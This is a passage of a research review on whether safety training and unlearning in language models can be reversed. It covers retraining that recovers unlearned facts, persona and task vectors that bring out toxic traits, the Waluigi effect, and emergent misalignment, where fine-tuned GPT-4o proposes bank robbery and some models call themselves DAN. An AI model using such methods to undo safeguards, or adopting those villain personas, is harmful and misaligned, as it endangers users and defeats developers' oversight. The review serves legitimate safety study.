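Later work suggests that the problem is more general. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) points out that early tokens influence all later predictions, so they contribute more to the weight changes during training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that refusal examples and DPO both mainly change predictions near the start of an answer. Each update leaves the later predictions close to the base model's, which keeps the next update to them small, so more training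 of the same kind does not help much.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, though it cites the 2024 measurements as evidence. Its own method deliberately keeps the effect of training early in the answer. The model first writes an assessment of the request, then a decision that controls the rest of the answer. The difference from an untrained model is largest around the decision and fades afterwards.

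Other recent methods affect tokens later in the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and measured how strongly this suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average effect was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety, and reports that the trained model differs greatly from the base model throughout its reasoning and answers on safety questions, but differs little on general ones.

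Training therefore doesn't have to be shallow. But these measurements all concern the words the model predicts. As with forbidden words in a prompt, the model may still represent the harmful content internally, and may even need to do so to avoid it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal signal of harm gets clearer as a harmful answer gets longer.

### Bringing back unlearned facts

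Unlearning should do better, since its purpose is removal. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines success strictly. For example, if a model has completely unlearned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should be the same as if the true year were 1949. Formally, the weights should have zero mutual information with the year.

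Nobody can check this directly, so they tested whether they could recover the facts. They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, using facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Since the retraining facts gave no clue to the test facts, a model that got those right must still have had them in its weights. They calculated

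recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to the model's other knowledge. Guessing on multiple-choice questions accounts for part of this figure, but guessing alone would produce a much lower one. When Deeb and Roger made unlearning with RMU so strong that accuracy on other material dropped to 25%, retraining still recovered much of the unlearned knowledge.

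The exception was a set of invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate for these was below 35% after two of the three methods. Even a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so there was little sign of remaining knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. Tests that teach a model new facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look better than it is.

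Failing to recover a fact does not prove that it is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different way, retraining on some of them might not recover the others. To check whether retraining could recover hidden facts, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, which left the knowledge intact. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

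### Retraining on something else

The retraining material doesn't have to resemble the forgotten facts closely. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) found that retraining on a small amount of public information could bring back forgotten text that the information did not contain. In one test, a model had unlearned text in which "Mark" followed "Anthony". As retraining made "Anthony" more likely again, "Mark" became more likely too. *BLUR* (2025) tested three unlearning methods and found that retraining on barely relevant text restored some forgotten answers, while closely related text restored more.

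Fine-tuning a network on unrelated material can restore what it had unlearned, probably because the forgotten and unrelated material share representations, so improving the network on one also restores the other. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) tracked a network's weights during unlearning and then during this kind of fine-tuning. The weights kept moving parallel to the path they had taken during unlearning, which random drift would not produce. This is evidence against the explanation that unlearning is so delicate that any change to the weights undoes it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) proposes that similar sentence structure drives much of the recovery, more than similar subject matter does.

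Retraining can restore unlearned knowledge when lighter interventions fail. In one test in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning reduced a model's score on the forgotten material from 78.9 to 0, and retraining brought it back to 78.2. Storing the weights at lower precision or intervening while the model ran did not restore the knowledge. Someone who could train the model could therefore recover facts that someone who could only use it could not.

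### Methods that aim at deeper removal

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that retraining easily reverses existing unlearning methods because they separate forgotten from retained material mainly along dominant components, the directions in which activations vary most. The proposed method also separates the two along minor components, where most of the change survives retraining.

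Another approach discards the old weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) applies ordinary unlearning to a model, then trains a new network with random starting weights to imitate its outputs. The new network can learn only from those outputs, so knowledge that stayed hidden in the old weights should not carry over. The drawback is that in these experiments the new network needed as many training steps as the original pretraining.

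*Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so there is nothing to remove afterwards. This can work for specialised knowledge, but it works less well for behaviours like refusing or insulting, because a model trained on data without insults could hardly recognise one.

### One axis for a trait and its opposite

If training leaves a behaviour's representation in place, the same representation may serve both the behaviour and its opposite. In the toxicity results, for example, Yang and colleagues found neurons whose *v* pointed away from toxicity. When they reversed the sign of these vectors and read them with the logit lens, the reversed vectors promoted swear words. Adding more of such a neuron's output makes the text less toxic, and subtracting it makes the text more toxic.

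Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply this idea to character traits. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A language model writes a set of questions and five pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair encouraging a trait and the other discouraging it. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. The persona vector *v* is the average activation with the trait minus the average without it, calculated in the same way as the refusal direction. Adding a multiple of *v* brings out the trait, and subtracting one (negative steering) reduces it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests using negative steering to correct unwanted traits that fine-tuning has introduced.

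Part of the symmetry comes from the subtraction itself. Swapping the two groups of answers turns v into −v, so reversing the sign of a vector for "evil rather than good" gives a vector for "good rather than evil". This doesn't show that the model treats the two as opposites. To investigate that, Feng and colleagues extracted separate vectors for the two ends of five personality dimensions. Vectors for opposite ends had strongly negative cosine similarities, although the instructions used to produce them were probably close to opposites too.

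They also steered a model with each vector and had another model score the trait from 0 to 100:

| Trait | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | Twice the vector added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

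The vectors for "dependable" and "careless" are only approximately opposite. Subtracting "dependable" left the model fairly dependable, with a score of 68.9, while adding "careless" raised its carelessness score to 83.8. If the vectors were exact opposites, these two changes would be the same, but an answer could hardly earn both scores.

Feng and colleagues attribute the low scores for self-interest to safety training, which they think makes the model resist the trait. Yet developers also train models to be careful, and carelessness was easy to bring out, though this depended on the layer they steered. In Qwen2.5 7B, adding the "careless" vector at layer 20 gave a score of 84.4, but the score never exceeded 17.5 at the four other layers they tried. Without the same test on the base model, we can't tell whether training made either trait easier or harder to produce.

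Steering a model away from a trait may also produce something other than the opposite trait. *Persona Matters* (2026) describes negative steering with an "evil" vector as making a model "more good". Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, contrasted six traits with neutral behaviour, and describe the answers after negative steering as more neutral. Strong steering in either direction made the text incoherent, but coherence fell sooner and more sharply when they amplified the trait.

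The effect of subtracting an "evil" vector depends on which answers the evil ones were contrasted with. Suppose that activations average (0, 0) for neutral answers, (3, 1) for evil ones and (−1, 3) for kind ones. The vector from neutral to evil is (3, 1), and subtracting it from a neutral activation gives (−3, −1), which is far from the kind average. The vector from kind to evil is (4, −2), and subtracting half of it from the midpoint of the evil and kind averages, (1, 2), gives the kind average, (−1, 3).

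Positive and negative sentiment behave more like true opposites. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), a vector for positive versus negative sentiment in Gemma 2 2B had a success score of 0.64 on positive prompts and 0.16 on negative ones. Reversing the vector's sign changed these scores to 0.21 and 0.72.

A model can also move along such an axis without anyone editing its activations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a direction linked to the helpful character that chat models adopt by default. Certain prompts, and even some kinds of ordinary conversation, moved models away from the assistant end. The characters at the other end are not necessarily the assistant's opposites.

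### Reversing weights and rewards

Something similar works on a model's weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned a model on a task and subtracted its old weights from its new ones. They called the difference a task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original

They could then add a multiple of τ to the original weights or subtract it. For one test, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and measured how often each version of the model produced toxic text:

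| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 4.8% |
| Task vector added (the fine-tuned model) | 57% |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8% |
| Random vector added | 4.8% |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% |

Subtracting what the model had learned from toxic text worked better than training it on polite text, and barely affected its predictions of ordinary text. But subtraction can also remove much else that the model learned at the same time. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that plain subtraction could not make Llama 2 7B much less toxic without damaging other abilities, because the toxic task vector had a lot in common with vectors for unrelated tasks. Removing the shared part before subtracting solved the problem.

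A programming error at OpenAI showed what happens when the training signal itself changes sign. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how researchers trained GPT-2 to write text that people would rate highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original predictions. If r(y) is the rating of a text *y* and π₀(y) is its original probability, the ideal result of such training gives each text a probability proportional to

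π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where a smaller β allows larger changes. A bug reversed the sign of the reward. It also affected the sign of the penalty, and the model ended up writing fluent text with the worst possible ratings instead of gibberish. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so this was what the model learned to write.

Some invented numbers, with β = 1, show how strong the effect can be:

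| Kind of text | Rating | Original probability | After intended training | After training with the rating reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheerful | 2 | 30% | 76% | 1% |
| Neutral | 0 | 69% | 24% | 14% |
| Explicit | −6 | 1% | 0% | 85% |

A reward that steers a model away from the worst text has to identify that text, and the same information can make that text the model's most likely output.

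### Possible to reverse, but not necessarily easier

A shared axis shows that reversal is possible, but it doesn't show that training against a behaviour made reversal easier, because the axis may exist before that training begins. GPT-2 had its toxic neurons before DPO, and the model trained with the reversed reward started as an ordinary language model that had not been trained to be pleasant.

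To show that training made inversion easier, a study would have to apply the same prompts, steering or fine-tuning to a model before and after the training, and find that the trained version showed the behaviour sooner or more strongly. In the toxicity and unlearning experiments, training instead made the behaviour somewhat harder to produce, though still recoverable. GPT-2 produced toxic text without any intervention before DPO, but afterwards researchers had to amplify seven neurons to get the same level of toxicity. Llama 3 could answer questions about historical dates until unlearning, and then needed retraining on hundreds of other facts to do so again.

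## The argument that training for a trait strengthens its opposite

The Waluigi effect is the conjecture that training a model towards a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. It is named after Waluigi, the evil counterpart of the hero Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games. According to Know Your Meme's *Waluigi Effect*, a Twitter user applied the name to Microsoft's Bing chatbot on 20 February 2023, and Cleo Nardo published a long article about the effect on the forum LessWrong on 2 March.

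Some people use the name "Waluigi effect" for a weaker claim. *Waluigi Effect* (2023), an entry in the encyclopedia of the forum LessWrong, defines the effect as how easily a prompt can switch a model to the opposite personality. Nardo makes the stronger claim that training makes such switches easier. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules, show that the switches happen, but not that training made them easier.

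### A model as a cast of characters

Nardo starts from the idea that a language model simulates characters. To predict how a text continues, the model has to work out what kind of character is speaking. Until the text settles this, the prediction is a weighted average over all the characters who might be speaking. The weight of a character *X* is proportional to

P(X) · P(text so far | X)

so a character gains weight if it was likely to begin with and would probably have said what the text contains.

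On this view, calling a character honest and clever improves the model's answers only if people described that way usually give good answers in the training text. If a prompt gives Jane an IQ of 9,000, the model is more likely to continue it as fiction, where supposed geniuses often make silly mistakes. Adding that the story is true can't fix this, because the model can treat that sentence as part of the story too.

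Nardo's main example is a chatbot called Bob, who insists that he hates croissants. Bob may be sincere (a Luigi), or he may love croissants and be hiding this from a government that bans them (a Waluigi). Both would have said the same things so far, so the model assigns some probability to each.

Such hidden opposites are common in human writing. A forum that bans discussion of pink elephants probably has members who discuss them, and a town that bans motorbike gangs probably has some of them. In stories, a hero's traits help a reader guess the villain's. *101 Dalmatians* opens with a kind couple who love dogs and soon introduces Cruella de Vil, who is cruel and wants dogs for their fur. Nardo argues that a model trained on such text learns to expect the opposite of whatever a prompt or developer insists on.

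### What it costs to specify the opposite

Nardo also argues from the amount of information needed to describe a character. A full description of a polite, well-informed assistant is long, but once a model has it, a few reversals are enough to describe the assistant's opposite. In symbols,

K(Waluigi | Luigi) ≪ K(Waluigi)

Here K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. The left side is the extra length needed if Luigi is already available. Nardo suggests that −log₂ P(X) would be a better measure for a language model, where P(X) is the probability the model assigns to the character. By that measure, a character with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits.

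The inequality leaves out the cost of overcoming the training, as a later commentator pointed out. Training a model to be polite makes "polite" much more likely than "rude", and a prompt has to reverse that preference. The following invented numbers, in bits, show how the two costs can combine:

| | Complex character, before training | Complex character, after training | Simple trait, before training | Simple trait, after training |
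| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describing what the good and bad versions share | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Choosing the bad version | 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Total cost of the bad version | 21 | 12 | 2 | 12 |

Training shortens the description needed to bring out the complex villain by 20 bits and adds only 11 bits of resistance, so the villain becomes easier to bring out. For the simple trait, training shortens the description by almost nothing, so the bad version becomes harder to bring out. The same commentator argued that training a model to be kind should not make unkindness easier to bring out, since a pretrained model already knows what "unkind" means. If training added 30 bits of resistance, even the complex villain would become harder to bring out. The argument therefore shows only how the Waluigi effect could occur.

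It is also unclear what counts as the opposite. The opposite of a Christian preacher could be a Satanist, an atheist or a scientist, and some behaviours, such as answering every question with the word "plant", have no natural opposite. Researchers testing for the effect have to specify the opposite in advance, or almost any bad behaviour could count as confirmation.

### Whether a bad character stays bad

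Nardo also conjectures that Waluigis are stable end states, which a model enters more easily than it leaves. A sincere Luigi is always polite, while a Waluigi is sometimes polite and sometimes rude. One rude reply therefore rules out Luigi, but a polite reply doesn't rule out Waluigi. Nardo cites conversations in which Bing's chatbot turned hostile and did not become friendly again.

This conjecture could be false even if training does make the opposite easier to bring out, because a model might misbehave for one reply and then recover. One reader reported roughly this from an informal test in which a jailbreak produced one harmful answer, but ChatGPT returned to its normal behaviour when the reader asked for more.

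Other readers pointed out that polite replies do count against Waluigi, even if they never rule him out. Suppose Luigi always writes "A", Waluigi writes "A" or "B" with equal probability, and both start with a weight of one half. Each "A" doubles the odds in favour of Luigi, so after *n* of them the probability of Waluigi is

1 / (2ⁿ + 1)

The chance that a "B" ever appears is only 50%, however long the text becomes.

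The result changes if the model can see only the most recent text. With a memory of ten letters, the probability of Waluigi never falls below 1 in 1,025, so a "B" will eventually appear. If Waluigi writes only "B" from then on, the model can't return to Luigi. Nardo accepted that limited memory favours Waluigis, but conceded that the switch isn't inevitable, since a model can get stuck in other states, such as repeating one word forever. In this example, a memory of 100 letters would reduce the minimum to about 1 in 10³⁰. Real characters are harder to tell apart, so the evidence against a Waluigi would build up more slowly.

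The asymmetry also depends on the model's training text. Stories contain good characters who pretend to be bad, such as double agents, though Nardo thought them too rare to matter much. Readers suggested training on conversations in which an assistant makes a small mistake and then corrects itself, to teach the model that one bad reply does not mean the assistant is a villain.

### Early objections

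One reader objected that the evidence for the main claim was weak. It came largely from Bing's chatbot, which may have behaved badly because its fine-tuning was poor. ChatGPT seemed to be a counterexample, since its fine-tuning had made it more resistant to hostile prompts.

The same reader argued that Nardo had not separated the Waluigi effect from growing capability. A more capable model can follow stranger instructions, including elaborate jailbreaks that a weaker model would not understand. If a new model is both more capable and more heavily trained to behave, and people find new ways to make it misbehave, the extra training need not be the cause. The reader also proposed that Nardo register predictions in advance and test base and fine-tuned models blind.

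The third objection is that reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that show more of the desired trait and never rewards its opposite, so it is unclear why this training would make the model more inclined to show that opposite.

Nardo's argument does not require such a reward, because a Waluigi who behaves well during training earns the same ratings as a Luigi. Suppose a model initially gives a weight of 50% to sincere characters, 5% to pretenders and 45% to openly bad ones. Training then keeps characters in proportion to how often they behave well, which is always for the sincere ones, 90% of the time for the pretenders and never for the rest:

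| Character | Weight before training | Weight after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sincere | 50% | 91.7% |
| Pretending | 5% | 8.3% |
| Openly bad | 45% | 0% |

The pretenders gain weight, as Nardo expects, but the total weight of bad characters falls from 50% to 8.3%. Further training would also reduce the pretenders' share unless they behaved exactly like sincere characters during training. So a hidden bad character can become more prominent while the model as a whole becomes less likely to behave badly. The bad behaviour becomes easier to bring out only if a prompt can reveal a pretender more easily than it could have called up an openly bad character before.

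### Personas as factors in a product

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, formalise the Waluigi effect as a theorem and propose a mechanism for it. They call the effect an empirical phenomenon, citing sources that include Nardo's article and the forum's encyclopedia entry.

They describe a model at a single step as a probability distribution P over outcomes, such as possible next words. They treat each persona as a distribution of its own, and combine the personas in a weighted product:

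P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · … · Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

The weights β are non-negative and sum to 1, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Nardo averages the characters' probabilities instead of multiplying them, so a single character with enough weight can make an answer likely. In a product, an answer is unlikely overall if one heavily weighted persona gives it a very low probability. Products also fit the output step of a language model, where adding scores amounts to multiplying probabilities.

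A persona's log-profile shows which outcomes it favours. It is the logarithm of the probability the persona gives to an outcome, minus the average of that logarithm over the model's own predictions:

vᵢ(o) = log Pᵢ(o) − average of log Pᵢ under P

For example, suppose a model can give three kinds of answer, and that Luigi and Waluigi have equal weight. With logarithms to base 2, their profiles are:

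| Answer | Luigi's probability | Waluigi's probability | Model's probability | Luigi's profile | Waluigi's profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly | 64% | 4% | 25% | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Neutral | 32% | 32% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hostile | 4% | 64% | 25% | −2.5 | 1.5 |

Lee and colleagues compare two profiles using an inner product. They multiply the profiles outcome by outcome, then average the results, weighted by the model's probabilities. The inner product of Luigi and Waluigi in the table is −1.75, and the negative sign means that they mostly favour different answers. The norm of a profile, which measures its size, is the square root of its inner product with itself. Luigi's norm is 1.5.

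A profile is a list of preferences over outcomes, unlike the persona vectors of the previous section, which are directions in a model's activations.

### Why Waluigi has to grow

If the personas stay the same and only their weights change, the resulting change in the model is approximately a weighted sum of their profiles:

log [P′(o) / P(o)] ≈ Δβ₁v₁(o) + Δβ₂v₂(o) + … + Δβₙvₙ(o)

Theorem 19 assumes that Luigi's weight rises by δ while the norm of the whole change stays below a small limit ε. Lee and colleagues give two reasons for this limit. First, developers often penalise a model during training for moving far from its original predictions, which for small changes is equivalent to limiting the norm. Second, Lee and colleagues prove that if every persona in a model does better, by its own log-probability score, under the combined distribution than under its own, such a combination still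 exists after any sufficiently small change.

To see what the limit implies, take the inner product of the change with Luigi's profile. A change with norm at most ε can have an inner product of at most ε‖v_L‖ with it, where ‖v_L‖ is the norm of Luigi's profile. So, apart from a small approximation error,

δ‖v_L‖² + Σ Δβⱼ⟨vⱼ, v_L⟩ ≤ ε‖v_L‖

where the sum covers all the other personas and the angle brackets denote the inner product. The first term is the push towards Luigi from his extra weight. If it exceeds the limit on the right, changes in the other weights have to cancel the excess.

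Suppose Luigi's weight rises by 0.1, his profile has norm 2, the limit is 0.05, and Waluigi's inner product with Luigi is −2. The push towards Luigi is 0.1 × 2² = 0.4, but the limit allows only 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. Suppose also that the only other persona whose weight changes is a neutral one, whose inner product with Luigi is zero. Then a rise in Waluigi's weight must cancel the remaining 0.3. Each unit of his weight cancels 2, so it must rise by at least 0.3 / 2 = 0.15.

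This depends on how small the limit is. If the model could change by 0.2 instead of 0.05, the right side would be 0.4 and Waluigi's weight would not have to grow. The theorem therefore applies when Luigi's weight rises a lot but the model's behaviour hardly changes. Training for a trait usually aims to change behaviour, so this may not be the relevant case.

### What has to lose weight

The weights always sum to 1, so if Luigi gains 0.1 and Waluigi gains 0.15, something else must lose 0.25. In the example this was the neutral persona. If the persona that loses weight resembles Luigi, its loss cancels part of the push towards him, and Waluigi has less to do. With the other numbers unchanged, the inequality gives:

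| Inner product with Luigi of the persona that loses weight | Weight it loses | Least that Waluigi must gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (neutral) | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 |

The last row is for a benevolent persona whose profile is 0.75 times Luigi's. When Luigi gains 0.1 and this persona loses 0.1, the net change is 0.025 times Luigi's profile. The norm of this change is exactly 0.05, so Waluigi need not grow. Training could plausibly do this, for instance by replacing a generally helpful persona with a similar one that follows the developer's style.

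The general form of Theorem 19 allows for this by subtracting a term for aligned personas that lose weight. Lee and colleagues then state a special case in which Waluigi is the only persona opposed to Luigi and no aligned persona loses weight. They conclude that Waluigi must then grow whenever ε is less than δ‖v_L‖, again ignoring the approximation error.

However, they define a persona as aligned if its inner product with Luigi is zero or more, which includes neutral personas. Read literally, the special case means that only Waluigi can lose the weight that Luigi gains. But taking weight from Waluigi would push the model further towards Luigi and exceed the limit. So no change in the weights can satisfy all the conditions in the cases where, under the theorem, Waluigi's weight must grow.

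A simple repair is to take the weight from a neutral persona. Its inner product is zero, so the calculation still works. But the special case then requires a neutral persona with enough weight to supply both Luigi and Waluigi, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that training would take the weight from there.

### One model, several sets of weights

The same change in a model's predictions can correspond to very different changes in the weights. Suppose that Waluigi's profile is −0.5 times Luigi's, which gives the inner product of −2 used above, and that the neutral persona considers every outcome equally likely, so its profile is zero. The benevolent persona still has 0.75 times Luigi's profile. Each row below describes one way to change the weights:

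| Luigi | Waluigi | Similar benevolent persona | Neutral persona |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.1 | +0.15 | 0 | −0.25 |
| +0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| +0.017 | −0.017 | 0 | 0 |

All three changes add 0.025 times Luigi's profile to the model's log-probabilities, apart from rounding in the last row, so they produce the same predictions. Waluigi's weight rises in the first row, stays the same in the second and falls in the third. If Luigi's profile lowers the probability of hostile answers, they become less likely in all three cases, even the first, where Waluigi's weight rises.

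A researcher therefore could not infer a change in Waluigi's weight from the model's predictions at that step. Lee and colleagues also prove that any distribution can be split into any number of distinct personas. In their proof that small changes preserve a mutually beneficial combination, they keep all the weights fixed and adjust the personas slightly instead, so Waluigi gains no weight under that description of the trained model.

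The theorem has no term for the effect of a later prompt, so it doesn't show that training makes the opposite trait easier to elicit, which is how Nardo stated the effect. A Waluigi with a larger weight might be easier to elicit if personas were real parts of a model that a prompt could strengthen or weaken individually. But Lee and colleagues caution that their personas need not correspond to identifiable circuits, and that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are heuristic names for components of a probability model. They describe the analysis as a theoretical baseline, not an account of the mechanism in any particular model.

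### Bringing out the bad persona first

In Theorem 21, which they call Waluigi shattering, Lee and colleagues compare two ways to make a set *A* of bad outcomes less likely. The first is to strengthen Luigi, and the second is to deliberately bring out Waluigi and then suppress it. They conclude that the second reduces the probability of *A* more for the same limit on how far the model may change.

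The argument treats the personas' profiles as the only directions in which training can move the model. To measure how useful these directions are, it uses a function g that equals 1 − P(A) for bad outcomes and −P(A) for all others. The largest possible reduction in the probability of *A* is approximately

ε × (length of the part of g that the profiles can reproduce)

If bad outcomes have a probability of 10%, g has length √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. Suppose the existing profiles can reproduce a part of g with length 0.18. With a limit of 0.05, training can lower the probability by 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.009, from 10% to 9.1%.

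Bringing out a new persona adds another direction. Only the part of its profile that is perpendicular to all the existing ones helps, because training could already move the model in the other directions. If that perpendicular part captures a further 0.24 of g, the total length becomes

√(0.18² + 0.24²) = 0.3

The greatest reduction is now 0.015, which lowers the probability of bad outcomes to 8.5%.

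The formula squares the new part's contribution, so a persona that strongly avoids bad outcomes in some new way would help just as much as one that seeks them. The theorem shows that training can do more when more directions are available, whether or not the new persona is bad.

Theorem 21 also requires Waluigi's profile to add a new direction to those of the existing personas. In Theorem 19, he is already one of the personas, so his profile adds no new direction and bringing him out would give no advantage. The main text omits this condition from its statement of Theorem 21, but the full version in the appendix includes it.

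Lee and colleagues set the same limit for the final step of both strategies, but they don't account for the effects of first bringing Waluigi out. Training a model to produce bad answers makes those answers more likely and moves the model away from its original predictions, so part of the later suppression may only undo that damage.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that eliciting a trait during training can reduce it when the model is later used. This gives some experimental support to the broader idea that bringing out a trait can help suppress it, but the paper suggests a different explanation, that models learn only what they do not already predict.

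## Tests of whether training against a behaviour makes reversal easier

Testing whether training against a behaviour makes reversal easier requires comparing two copies of the same model, only one of which was trained against the behaviour. The claim holds if that copy needs a simpler prompt, a weaker push along a steering direction or fewer training examples than the other to show the behaviour.

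Suppose that the behaviour is insulting users, and that a researcher fine-tunes both copies on insults. These invented numbers give the share of answers that contain an insult afterwards:

| Insults in the fine-tuning data | Untrained copy | Trained copy, if training adds resistance | Trained copy, if the claim is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 20% | 3% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 30% | 65% |
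| 10,000 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The two possibilities look very different with 100 insults but the same with 10,000, because by then every copy has learned to insult people. Comparing how far each copy has moved would also be misleading. In the last row, the trained copies have risen by 70 points and the untrained one by 60, but only because the untrained one started higher. Most real studies provide only one row of this table, often the last.

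### Broad hostility from narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes made it give malicious answers on subjects unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. It looks like an inversion because OpenAI had trained the model to be helpful and harmless, and the new data contained no instructions to be hostile to people.

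Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests with bad answers, then asked it 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance led to more misaligned answers than fine-tuning on insecure code, and fine-tuning on good advice did not cause misalignment. When they asked a model fine-tuned on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

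They then ran the same fine-tuning on a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had removed safety-related requests and refusals from this version's training data and rewarded it for answering everything. Before it was fine-tuned on the bad advice, it already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Afterwards, it was about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained version was after the same fine-tuning.

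Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Wang and colleagues used o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and a helpful-only version of it. They rewarded the models for inaccurate answers they wrote themselves, rather than showing them bad answers. The helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. The researchers suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from what it writes itself. If a safety-trained model rarely writes anything malicious, there is little malicious behaviour for the training to reinforce.

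This is the closest published comparison to the required experiment, and it does not support the claim that training against a behaviour makes reversal easier. Safety training made no meaningful difference in one case and protected the model in the other. But both results have weaknesses. Six thousand examples may be enough to hide any difference in how much training reversal takes. In the reinforcement learning runs, the researchers evaluated the latest version of each model that was still coherent, so the two models may not have had the same amount of training. OpenAI had also trained the helpful-only model to be a helpful assistant, so it is not an untrained baseline.

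Another of their experiments would better measure how much bad data it takes to make a model misaligned. They kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. If the helpful-only model needed a larger share of bad examples than the safety-trained one, that would be evidence that training against a behaviour makes reversal easier.

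### The characters involved

To find out what fine-tuning on bad advice changes inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents. They picked the 1,000 latents whose activity rose most after the fine-tuning, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreaks. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other nine activate on sarcasm, including one for sarcastic advice that is the opposite of common sense.

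Their explanation is that the model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them bad. A bad character is more likely to give bad car advice, so fine-tuning on such advice strengthens that character, including its other behaviour. This fits the written reasoning of the models trained by reinforcement learning, in which some called themselves a "bad boy", "AntiGPT", or DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character from a well-known jailbreak.

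The toxic persona latent is a poor match for the Waluigi idea in the previous section, although "AntiGPT" sounds like a Waluigi. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the base model's activations, so the latent reflects something the model had learned before its training as a good assistant. The latent also responds to villains in general, and a model that already represents villains doesn't need to construct one by reversing the assistant.

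A later paper, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), tested the reversal more directly. It examined the latents whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. The latent that fell furthest is most active on the marker that opens every assistant reply, and it also responds to clear explanatory writing. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models and kept their answers coherent. Subtracting it from the original model made the answers more creative, abstract and whimsical. If the villain were the assistant with the sign reversed, this should have produced the villain. Many of the other latents that could repair a misaligned model were also poor at causing misalignment. Misalignment therefore seems to involve at least two separate changes, a loss of the assistant and a gain of a villain, and the loss alone is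 not enough to cause it.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found the same pair of changes in four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made up to 62% of its answers misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did, so the training apparently has to show the assistant answering like a villain.

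The change is also easy to undo. After 6,000 examples of insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, and the same number of examples of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not quite returned to their original level after 720 examples. This easy reversal is hard to reconcile with the idea that models enter a bad character more easily than they leave it. However, Nardo's version of that idea was about changes within one conversation, and these experiments changed the weights.

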